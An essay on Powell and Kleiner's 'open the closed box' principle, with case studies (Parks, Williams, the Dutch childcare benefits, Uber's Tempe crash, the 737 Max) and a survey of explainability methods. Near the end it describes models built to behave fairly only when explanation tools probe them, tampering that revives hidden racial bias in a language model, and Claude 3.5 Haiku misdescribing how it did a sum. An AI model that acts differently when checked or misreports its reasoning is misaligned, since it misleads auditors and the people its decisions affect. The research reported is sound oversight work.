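# Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner on opening the closed box of AI

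## What is the closed box, and why do Powell and Kleiner want it opened?

Software now helps decide who gets a job interview, a bank loan or bail (examples from IAI's *AI and the end of reason*). The people affected often cannot find out how the software reached its result, and sometimes its makers cannot either. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner, in *The AI Dilemma* (2023), prefer the term closed box. "Open the closed box" is the second of the book's seven principles for responsible technology. By this, Powell and Kleiner mean that people outside a company, including anyone its software has harmed, must be able to learn how the software and the company reach their decisions.

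### The book and its authors

Powell was a consultant and former Canadian television presenter who taught at New York University. She died on June 3, 2025. Kleiner, her business partner, is a former editor-in-chief of the management magazine *strategy+business* and also teaches at the university.

The book began as Powell's undergraduate thesis in sociology at Columbia University, which SupplyChainBrain identifies as "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". She wanted to know whether AI companies could regulate themselves. In Imaginize World's *Art Kleiner transcript*, Kleiner told the interviewer Jane McConnell that the short answer was no, but that in some respects they will have to. Part of Powell's evidence came from people in the industry, including one who worked on programs that searched social media for hate speech and for adults preying on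 minors. When this worker asked clients whether they wanted her to track what the programs found, they refused because knowing would have made them legally liable. They wanted to keep the box closed, with a system that would spare them from ever hearing about the findings.

Powell explained where the principles came from in CXOTalk's *Building Ethical AI* (2024), an interview aimed at executives. When she went back to school in 2017, it seemed to her that every other company was publishing its own principles of responsible technology, and much of this struck her as lip service. She compared the statements, and what they had in common became, in essence, the seven principles. The call for openness therefore drew on the industry's own statements, and her objection was to how companies acted on them. As a company grows, she said, investors and competitors push it into compromises that it did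 not have to make at the start.

Powell and Kleiner's seven principles are to be intentional about risk to humans, open the closed box, reclaim data rights for people, confront and question bias, hold stakeholders accountable, favor loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction. Loosely coupled systems spread decisions around so that one failure does not bring down everything, and creative friction means letting people with different views slow a project down.

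Kleiner described to McConnell four "logics", or ways of thinking about a decision on AI. Engineers are loyal to the quality of their work and to whoever pays for it, and they expect to find the bugs once real people use the product. Corporate logic is about survival, growth and returns to shareholders, and Kleiner thinks the wish for a good reputation is usually too weak to withstand those pressures. Governments have the force of law but cannot pay technical experts what private firms pay. Only people who use social justice logic start from the person outside the box. They ask what will happen to people, and who is looking out for those who could lose a home or a livelihood to a system they have no chance to question.

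### The vocabulary

Powell and Kleiner write about algorithmic, autonomous and automated systems, which they call Triple-A systems. They also call them sociotechnical, which means that the systems depend as much on people and social arrangements as on the technology, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Dilemma*.

Several other terms in this debate are easy to confuse, so an example helps. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications.

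- **Transparency** is disclosure of facts about the system: that the bank uses it at all, what data it learned from, how the bank tested it.
- **Explainability** is the ability to give a particular applicant a reason she can understand, for instance that her debts were too large for her income.
- A **counterfactual explanation** is a statement of what would have had to be different. With $5,000 less debt, she would have got the loan.
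- **Interpretability** is the technical study of how the model's internal workings turn an application into a score.
- An **audit** is an examination of the model or the bank against stated criteria, by someone who is supposed to be independent of both.

A bank can achieve some of these without the others. For example, it could publish three hundred pages about its model without helping the applicant understand the refusal. Within interpretability, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) separates local methods, which explain a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behavior across a whole dataset. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects the bank of discriminating wants a global one.

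### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), gave three reasons why an outsider may be unable to see how an algorithm works. First, a company or state may hide the workings to keep an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming the system. Second, most people cannot read code and would learn nothing from it if a company posted it online. Third, the model itself may be too complex, as in Burrell's example of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might describe a numeral as a loop and a stroke, but the network does not break the task into parts that a person would recognize, so even an expert with full access cannot give its "reasons" in ordinary terms.

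Disclosure removes secrecy, and plain language or an expert working on the person's behalf makes up for missing expertise. Neither remedy does much about complexity. Even open-source models remain black boxes, according to IBM's *What is black box AI?*, because users still cannot interpret what happens inside each layer of the network while it runs. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, warned that explanation will get harder as models grow, and perhaps become intractable.

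Powell and Kleiner mostly use "closed box" to mean secrecy. On Kleiner's website, they describe four of the principles as a response to "risk, secrecy, bias and data misuse", where "secrecy" plainly refers to the closed box. Kleiner has been less consistent about complexity. When SupplyChainBrain suggested to him that some algorithms are too complex for people to understand, he disagreed, saying the box is closed because the systems scour masses of unstructured text and images and learn the patterns as they go. This doesn't rebut the suggestion, because a system that forms its own patterns from masses of text is close to what Burrell meant by complexity. Engineers didn't write the rules such a system follows, so they can't disclose them.

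Kleiner's position had changed by January 2026, when the podcast The Curious Advantage released an interview with him. In it, he borrowed a comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Nobody can ask a toddler who says "cat" how he knew to use that word for that animal. Kleiner said that language models likewise "can't be queried in an ordinary way". But people can measure a system's output against what its makers intended, if the company is open to it.

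### Why the code is not enough

That concession would defeat the principle if it applied only to models. But Kleiner told TechTarget that the box includes the company, the engineers and the whole arrangement of people, processes and code that produced the system, as well as the algorithm.

The argument starts from what source code leaves out. If a court obtained every line of the bank's loan software, it might find an instruction to refuse anyone who scores below 620. It would not learn why somebody picked 620, whether anybody tried 580, or whether a junior analyst objected. If the score came from a trained model, the court also could not tell from the code what the score means.

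The reasons for an AI system's decisions lie in choices that people made. They decided what the system was for, chose its data and type of model, weighed the harm of refusing a good customer against the cost of a bad loan, added safeguards or left them out, and settled when staff could overrule the machine. These choices leave traces in meetings, emails and budgets, and the people who made them can answer questions about them in a way a neural network cannot. Powell and Kleiner therefore want the choices visible along with the code. In the CXOTalk interview, Powell spoke of sharing "the business decisions or business assumptions" built into it.

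She also said that people like to keep influencing the results after launch, even when they have automated something. They modify the data, add more of it, or adjust the model until the results look the way they expected, and much of this goes unmeasured. She added that tools already exist for teams to document their work as they go, but companies may choose not to use them. If she is right, nobody inside some companies could now reconstruct the explanation that outsiders want.

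Storey, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2022) set a broad goal for research on explainable AI, much like Powell and Kleiner's. They want the rules, data, assumptions and development processes behind a model to be understandable to managers, users, customers, auditors and citizens.

Companies would have to be made to open the box, because self-regulation is unlikely to do it. Firms that prefer not to know what their own systems find will hardly volunteer it to strangers. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, put the problem best in an interview that Kleiner quotes in *The best books for understanding AI and its effect on people*. She said the burden is now on the public to prove that algorithms do harm, and she wants it "on the companies who profit from using them". Those companies hold most of the evidence. The refused applicant has one letter, while the bank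 has the model, the test results and the files of everyone else who applied. If she has to prove her case while the bank keeps all of that to itself, she will probably lose.

Still, the argument has a gap. A complete record of the bank's choices would explain why the system was built the way it was, but not why it turned down this applicant and accepted her neighbor. That requires a local or counterfactual explanation of the single decision, and the model's complexity is again an obstacle to producing one.

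### What each audience needs

Kleiner told TechTarget that the principle means both transparency and explainability. But Powell told CXOTalk, "For me, it's less about transparency and more about explainability," and added that an explanation has to work for engineers, regulators and individuals.

The box is open to engineers if a colleague can follow what the builder did, including the commercial assumptions behind it. Engineers are the easiest audience to serve because they share the builder's vocabulary and often work for the same employer.

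Regulators and the auditors who work with them want to know whether a company has broken the law. Auditors need records of where the data came from, what tests the company ran, and what it did about the failures. A simple story about how the model works is almost useless to them. Powell expected the European Union's rules to bring outside auditors into companies "whether you like it or not", and advised executives to adjust their business early.

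Her third audience is a person whom facial recognition has mistaken for a criminal. Powell asked how the accused can defend herself, how her lawyer can defend her, and how a judge can reach any ruling if the system is proprietary and only the manufacturer can see into it. Because the lawyer and the judge also need the explanation, it must do more than satisfy the accused and be specific enough for two sides to dispute in court.

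Michael Krigsman, who was interviewing Powell, said there are many steps between an explainable algorithm and a person getting a wrong decision reversed, including a customer service channel where people can complain. He asked how far companies had got with this. Powell replied that it depends on where you live, then talked about investment in AI in different countries. The question deserved a better answer, because an explanation changes nothing for people who have nowhere to take a complaint.

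One document will not serve all these readers. Built In's *Does Explainable AI Have a Future?* says that end users need intuitive, non-technical reasons while regulators need traceable documentation, and concludes that a single explanation for everybody is difficult to construct. McConnell, summing up the book for her listeners, listed technical people, executives, auditors, lawyers, regulators, customers and the general public, and said the explanations they need are "going to be very different".

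### "Every stakeholder" or "any observer"

The principle has been published in two wordings that require different degrees of openness. The description that the publisher supplied to library catalogs reads "Enable every stakeholder to understand the logic and provenance of AI systems". Logic here presumably means how a system gets from input to result, and provenance where the system and its data came from. In the other wording, "any observer" must be able to understand, rather than every stakeholder.

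Stakeholders have something to gain or lose. They include the applicant, the bank's staff, the regulator, and arguably everyone in a neighborhood where the bank has stopped lending. Observers have no such stake and could be journalists, graduate students, competitors, or fraudsters who want to learn which answers get a loan approved. If any observer must be able to understand the system, the company has to publish how it works, which conflicts with its right to keep trade secrets. A duty to stakeholders lets the company give different people different information, perhaps giving a regulator the full files in confidence and an applicant the reasons in her own case.

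"Every stakeholder" is a harder standard to meet in another respect, though. A company might argue that it satisfies "any observer" by putting the information where a determined person could find and study it. But "every stakeholder" includes people who don't know that an algorithm judged them, who would never think to look, and who may not read the language of the report. The catalog description also uses the verb "understand", and a company that took it literally would have to check whether people do understand, which is much more work than disclosure. Storey and colleagues are more cautious, and want a model accessible "to as many people as possible or necessary".

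The stakeholder wording fits Powell's interviews better, because the three audiences she named all have a stake and each needs something different. It is also easier to defend, because a right of inspection for people with no stake would need a separate argument, probably one about journalists and researchers who find harms that the victims cannot see.

### Do the other six principles depend on this one?

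When the hosts of The Curious Advantage later asked Kleiner which of the seven principles mattered most, he first said that all of them did, then chose opening the closed box, because without it "you can't have any of the others". He explained that if people can't reliably question a tech company about what it is doing and why, the other principles are "vulnerable because you just don't know".

Bias is an awkward case for him because it can be detected without opening the box, as his own example from a few minutes earlier shows. A Chinese student at New York University asked a Chinese image generator for a picture of a woman taller than a man, and it returned a couple at a wedding, with the man taller. She tried six times and never got the picture. She found the bias without access to the training data or the company. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested for bias from the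 outside more systematically in their 2018 study *Gender Shades*. They ran photographs of more than a thousand members of parliament through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The error rate reached about 35 percent for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men.

So outsiders can find bias from outcomes alone if they can submit as many inputs as they like and know the right answers. A tester using photographs of politicians meets both conditions, but the bank's applicant, who gets one decision and cannot see anyone else's, meets neither. Some errors don't appear in the outcomes. If the bank refuses people who would have repaid, they never get the chance to prove it, and the bank's own figures look fine. Outcomes also don't reveal what caused a pattern. A skewed result could come from old data, a badly placed threshold or a deliberate choice,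 and a court would treat those very differently.

The remaining principles depend on openness to different degrees. Data rights depend on it almost completely, since people can't tell from a loan decision where their personal data went afterwards. Accountability also requires openness, to connect an injury to the person who made the relevant choice. But a company could weigh its risks carefully, loosen its structure and welcome dissent in its meetings, all in secret. Outsiders would then have no good grounds to believe it was doing so, which is a serious loss for Powell and Kleiner, who started by asking whether to trust companies. Kleiner's claim is therefore too strong for practicing the other principles, but about right for checking them.

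### People cannot explain themselves either

Esther Dyson, the technology investor and writer, objects in her foreword to the book that people cannot explain most of their own decisions, and asks why a machine should be held to a higher standard than a loan officer.

Psychological research supports her view. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they cited things like the knit and the weave. Nobody mentioned the position. The reasoning people articulate may not be what led to their choice, yet writers on AI often assume it is. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, contrasts AI with human problem-solvers, "whose reasoning can be articulated and examined".

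The best reply is that institutions have never relied on introspection. When a judge writes that she refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings, her public reason is valuable because others can check it, whether or not it describes what happened in her brain. They can check whether he missed two hearings and whether she releases other people who missed two. If the reason is false, or if she applies it only to some defendants, a higher court can overturn her. A company can owe the same kind of account for a decision its software made, even if no one fully understands the network.

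Other differences between the machine and the loan officer favor a stricter standard for the machine. One officer's prejudice affects the people who come to one desk, and a refused applicant can try another bank, but a single model may be used at thousands of desks. Software is also easier to test in one respect, because an examiner can run the same application again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human official. And Powell and Kleiner mostly want to see decisions that an organization made over months, with time to write down its reasons, so Dyson's point about snap human judgment doesn't apply to them.

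It does apply to the most ambitious version of the principle, which demands a full and true account of what happened inside the model for every decision. No bank has ever got that from its staff. The stocking study also gives a reason to distrust easy explanations. The shoppers were fluent and sincere but wrong, and a system that produces a plausible reason on request may be no better, so a stated reason is useful only when an outsider can test it.

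## Which cases do the authors cite, and what would an explanation have changed?

Powell and Kleiner cite many real harms but seldom tie one to a single principle. When Powell explained the closed box to CXOTalk, she gave the example of a person whom facial recognition mistakes for a criminal, but named no actual victim. Kleiner told Imaginize World that their book recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which he used to illustrate how governments think. Powell's slides for a talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), put the same scandal under "Hold Stakeholders Accountable". Powell and Kleiner have also discussed the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. One version of the book's blurb adds the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data and Facebook's role in the Rohingya genocide.

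Closed boxes played a part in several of these cases, whichever principle Powell and Kleiner meant them to illustrate. An explanation might have prevented some of the harm. In others, it might only have helped the victims afterwards, or changed nothing.

### A mistaken face match

WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* describes how police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for shoplifting after a facial-recognition program matched him to the suspect. The suspect was several inches taller than Parks and, unlike him, had pierced ears. Parks spent ten days in the county jail before getting out on bail. Then he found on his phone a picture of a Western Union receipt from the day of the theft. It showed he was half an hour away from the scene within 10 or 15 minutes of the crime. Woodbridge dropped the charges, and Parks sued.

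The receipt cleared Parks. A facial-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and reports the stored faces whose numbers are closest to those of the face being searched. Seeing those numbers would not have helped him. He needed to know that a program had picked him, which photograph it had used, and exactly when and where the theft took place. The police could have told him all of that without knowing how the program worked.

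Police also needed to know how little a face match proves, but a warning is not always enough. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, based on a match from the Michigan State Police. The match report carried a warning that it was "an investigative lead only" and did not justify an arrest. Before the arrest, detectives showed his photograph in a lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the store's video, and she picked him. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a lineup. That rule would have protected Williams better than a fuller explanation of the software, because the detectives already had the warning and ignored it.

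The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that it had found eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi, would have cleared most of them before the arrest.

Powell's question about lawyers and judges is harder to dismiss, because most defendants have no timestamped receipt and have to attack the match itself. In June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court sided with one such defendant, Francisco Arteaga, who was charged with robbery. It held that his lawyers were entitled to learn which program had produced the match, how it worked and how often it made mistakes. Such an explanation comes after the arrest, so it can shorten the harm but not prevent it.

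### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs and reclaims the money if it decides they were not entitled to it. Kleiner told Imaginize World that an AI-based program had flagged people as likely fraudsters, particularly single parents, people with more than one job, and immigrants from Morocco and Turkey. He said the government forced 26,000 people to return benefits and 1,500 children were taken from their parents. He and Powell first heard about the case from one of the victims, a consultant and academic.

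His first figure is now too low, since the government had recognized about 40,000 parents as victims by 2025. His second figure needs a caveat. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed outside the home, but when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made removals more likely on average.

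Amnesty International described the software in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to give each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system gave no reasons for the scores, so neither the official nor the parent could see why an application had been selected. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million.

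But the model selected only some of the victims. Fraud investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped the payments of every family on the books. In a case centered on an agency in Eindhoven, they cut off more than 200 families. However people had come under suspicion, the tax authority's reading of the law ruined them. A parent who could not document some small part of the costs had to repay the benefit for the entire year, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

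Any official could have explained that rule in one sentence. Parents who asked what they had done wrong still got no clear answer, and when some of them obtained their files in 2019, the tax authority had blacked out whole pages. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA researcher Błażej Kuźniacki urges for more transparency around AI in tax* (2023) quotes a tax-law scholar who attributes the lack of explanation to the complexity of the models, but also to tax secrecy, sometimes trade secrecy, and Dutch legislation that did not allow anyone to check the automated decisions. He complains that tax authorities demand increasing openness from taxpayers while becoming less transparent themselves.

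Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven families, exposed the scandal along with two news organizations and a few persistent members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, tax officials, lawmakers and judges, and the cabinet resigned a month later. According to the University of Amsterdam article, Kuźniacki thinks the exposure might even show that the Netherlands is ahead of other countries, where similar cases could still be hidden.

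An earlier letter explaining which receipt was missing would have let some of these parents send it in. It would have done little for parents who no longer had the receipt, because they would still have lost everything under the rule.

Some officials also had the explanation years before they acted on it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the families. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also found, in a published report, that the families had been treated far too harshly. Powell was probably right to classify this case under accountability, since from 2017 nobody had both the power and the will to put things right.

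### The crash in Tempe

Powell's slides introduce self-driving cars through the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whether a car that cannot avoid hitting someone should hit, for example, a pregnant woman or a dog. The car in Tempe never faced a choice like that, because its software never recognized that a person was in the road.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

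The first public account favored Uber. Tempe's police chief said that the crash would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows, and a video from the car seemed to support this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sent people to the road at the same hour of night, and they could see considerably better than the video suggested. Uber gave the agency its recordings of the trip and a playback of what the sensors had picked up. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

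| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed it was stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected it to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the two predictions |
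| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed it was stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected it to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognized an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, and she walked steadily across the road the whole time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and predicted her path from the new label alone. It predicted that an "unknown object" would stay where it was and that a "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Uber also had not designed the software to allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

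With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally predicted that she would be in the car's path. It then did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had built in a pause for the software to check the hazard or the human to take over. The car gave Vasquez no signal when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake at its permitted limit of 7 meters per second squared only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would just sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had not set it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

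The report gives enough figures to estimate what a different design would have done. The car was about 50 meters away 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Within Uber's braking limits, including how abruptly the brakes could come on, it needed roughly 42 meters to stop. So it could have stopped for her if the software had kept the record of her earlier positions and recognized that she was crossing. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 meters away, too close to stop.

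The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and that the brakes could not have ranked conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

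The records also contradicted Vasquez, who told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Phone records showed she had been streaming a television show, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which could review its operators' behavior but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division.

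Most of this was hidden from the public, and Arizona did not require Uber to reveal it. The state had no process in which a company applied to test its cars and showed how it would keep people safe. If an examiner had asked what the car would do about someone crossing in the middle of a block, or what happened during the second before it braked, Uber's engineers could have answered from their own design, and the answers would have alarmed a competent examiner. An explanation beforehand had a better chance of saving a life here than in any of the other cases. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

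Some people inside the company already knew about safety problems before the investigation. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's self-driving unit, had emailed executives days before the crash to warn that the cars kept getting into accidents and that some operators were poorly trained.

The report was less useful for obtaining a remedy. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber before the end of March 2018, without any of these findings. If they had taken a suit for damages to trial, federal law would have barred the NTSB's report as evidence, and their lawyers would have had to prove the same facts from other records. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

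An interview with Powell and Kleiner includes the statement that an individual "went to jail" over the crash. If this refers to Vasquez, it is wrong. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Powell and Kleiner's larger complaint still holds, because prosecutors charged the operator and not the company that had designed the pause.

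### The Boeing 737 Max

The Boeing case concerns MCAS, a program on the 737 Max that used no machine learning. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots fought a system they had never heard of, and all 189 people on board died.

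Within two weeks, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to respond to it. Yet on March 10, 2019, MCAS helped bring down an Ethiopian Airlines plane, killing 157 people. The crew began the right procedure and cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

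The explanation might well have saved the first crew, but it came too late for them. It was not enough for the second crew, because the design was dangerous even for people who knew about it. By then, the Federal Aviation Administration had estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A congressional hearing in December 2019 revealed the analysis, a year after it was done.

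### Which kind of closed box did the harm?

In none of these cases was the main problem a model too complex to understand. Learned models contributed to three of them, and perhaps nobody could have said exactly why a program picked out Parks's face or classified Herzberg as a vehicle. But the investigators in Tempe did not need that explanation to trace Herzberg's death to written rules that discarded histories and delayed braking, and to a company that did not supervise its operators.

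Secrecy did the most damage with the 737 Max, where Boeing did not tell pilots about a program that could overpower them. In the Netherlands, it made the harm last longer. Elsewhere, the larger failure was that officials did not check the evidence or ask questions. Detroit's detectives had the warning in front of them, Woodbridge's could have compared two men's heights, and Arizona could have questioned Uber before allowing its cars on the road. The Dutch tax authority failed in both ways, since it hid the reasons from parents and ignored its own lawyer.

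This supports Powell and Kleiner's decision to count the company and its people as part of the box, but it does not show that inscrutable models are harmless, because famous cases are a skewed sample. Investigators examine a plane crash and can find a bad rule in a design document. When a bank's model turns down reliable borrowers for reasons nobody can describe, there is no visible accident to prompt an investigation.

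## Can technical tools explain an AI system to the people it affects?

A bank can explain exactly why it refused a loan if its model is simple enough. For example, an imaginary bank might start every applicant at 400 points, add 3 for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtract 40 for each missed payment and add 10 for each year of credit history. It lends to anyone who scores at least 520.

One applicant earns $50,000, has missed two payments and has three years of credit history. Her score is 400 + 150 − 80 + 30 = 500, so the bank refuses her. Its average applicant scores 590. Because the formula only adds and subtracts, the bank can calculate exactly how much her income, missed payments and credit history each contribute to the 90-point gap.

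| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $60,000 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −40 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 5 years | −20 |

Missed payments lowered her score the most, and she can check how many she missed against her own records. The bank can also give her a counterfactual explanation by telling her that with one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 540 and got the loan.

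Both explanations are true, but the bank could have given others. Suppose it compared her with someone it only just approved, who earns $40,000 and has no missed payments and no credit history. Her income would then count 30 points in her favor, whereas in the table it counts against her. Whoever writes the letter picks the comparison. The bank could also have given other counterfactuals, such as that she would have reached 520 with two more years of credit history or with an income of about $57,000. These may be more useful to her if the bank keeps the same formula, since she can wait two years but can't undo a missed payment.

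The formula also does not show why the bank set the cutoff at 520, when she would have qualified at 500, or why it counts years of credit history, which disadvantages young people and recent immigrants. Powell and Kleiner want companies to disclose such decisions.

### When the factors interact

In a neural network, the effect of each fact in an application depends on the others. This is because the network passes the application through layers of weighted sums and changes the results between layers, for instance by turning negative numbers into zeros. A second missed payment might ruin one applicant's chances and make no difference to another's.

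A single added rule can make the score harder to explain. Suppose the bank takes off another 60 points if an applicant has missed a payment and also has less than five years of credit history. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so it is unclear which one accounts for the 60 points.

SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the penalty using a rule from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each one moves the score. Whichever of the two conditions is added second triggers the full 60-point penalty, so each averages 30 points. This split is fair, but the number 30 appears nowhere in the bank's rules, and removing either condition would give her back all 60 points. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the averages from a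 sample.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula resembles the bank's original one, but it only approximates the model's results for people much like her.

A dishonest company could exploit these methods. LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial copies of real people's data, and software can tell the copies from the originals. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on the real data but not on the copies. The explanations then often attributed the decisions to an irrelevant factor. A company's attribution chart is therefore weak evidence unless someone independent can test the model the company actually uses.

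Counterfactuals avoid some of this, because anyone with access to the model can change one fact and see whether the decision changes. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a remedy that leaves the box closed. A bank can tell an applicant what would have got her the loan without showing her anything about the model or the company. That may be all she wants, but it falls well short of Powell and Kleiner's principle.

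*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that the main reasons for a decision are usually enough. It compares a model to the immune system. A patient can say that she was run down and caught a virus at a party, and a doctor can treat her without tracing every cell involved. Likewise, someone refused a loan needs the main reasons so that she can correct mistakes, appeal or improve her next application, and American credit law requires no more. This is sensible as long as the stated reasons are the main ones, but the approximations above cannot guarantee that.

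The bank could also keep its simple formula. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models, using data on home-equity loans. A team that included Cynthia Rudin of Duke University entered a model that people could read directly, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes. For decisions based on a few dozen numbers, a lender that chooses an unreadable model should have to show what it gains. No such readable alternative is available for software that reads letters or holds a conversation.

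### Tracing a language model

Large language models are harder to explain than credit models because they have billions of internal settings and handle almost any text. Interpretability researchers can now use a method called circuit tracing to follow some of what happens inside them. They break the model's internal activity into "features", each of which responds to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas. Then they calculate how strongly the features influence one another as the model answers a particular question, and draw the result as a graph. If the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph may show a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which leads to the answer "Austin".

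Somebody then has to sort the features into meaningful groups, which takes a lot of time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to a language model, along with a short description of each feature. The language model found the group for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those people had made. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of a model completing Wikipedia passages and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for a person to review, though they call this only a proof of concept.

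They could count 97 successes because they knew the middle step in advance, but nobody knows the middle steps of a decision to refuse a loan. Graphs of less tidy tasks are also harder to read. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 cases in which small language models failed to follow instructions, write code or solve math problems, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. Some patterns appeared, such as particular layers doing particular work, but the shapes of the graphs did not separate the failures into distinct types.

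The most relevant experiment for a borrower is by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's open model Gemma 3. The applicants in each pair had the same finances, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model treated the two groups alike, but the average difference between the groups inside the model grew from layer to layer, almost to the end.

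To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it back in the middle layers. Almost all the decisions they targeted then flipped. Pushing the model in one direction worked far better than pushing it in the other, and the reverse was true in a second model, Qwen2.5.

The experiment shows that training had suppressed the model's use of race without removing the information. It does not show that the model was secretly discriminating, because an ordinary applicant would never face a push that large. More realistic tampering could bring the bias back. One method used an attacking language model to reword the instructions without openly asking for discrimination. Another retrained fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of settings.

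Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the racial difference to particular features, using the same general kind of tool that circuit tracing relies on, but failed. They could tell a regulator that the model carried a risk, but not which part of it was responsible. A borrower would have learned nothing about her own case. Banks do not normally let a language model decide on credit by itself, partly because older methods usually predict better from tables of figures. But lenders may well use one to read the documents in an application.

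### Can the model explain itself?

Debevoise warns that asking a language model for its reasons, though much easier than using technical tools, will almost certainly produce an inaccurate answer, because the model has no information about how it reached its result. Anthropic's researchers found an example in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

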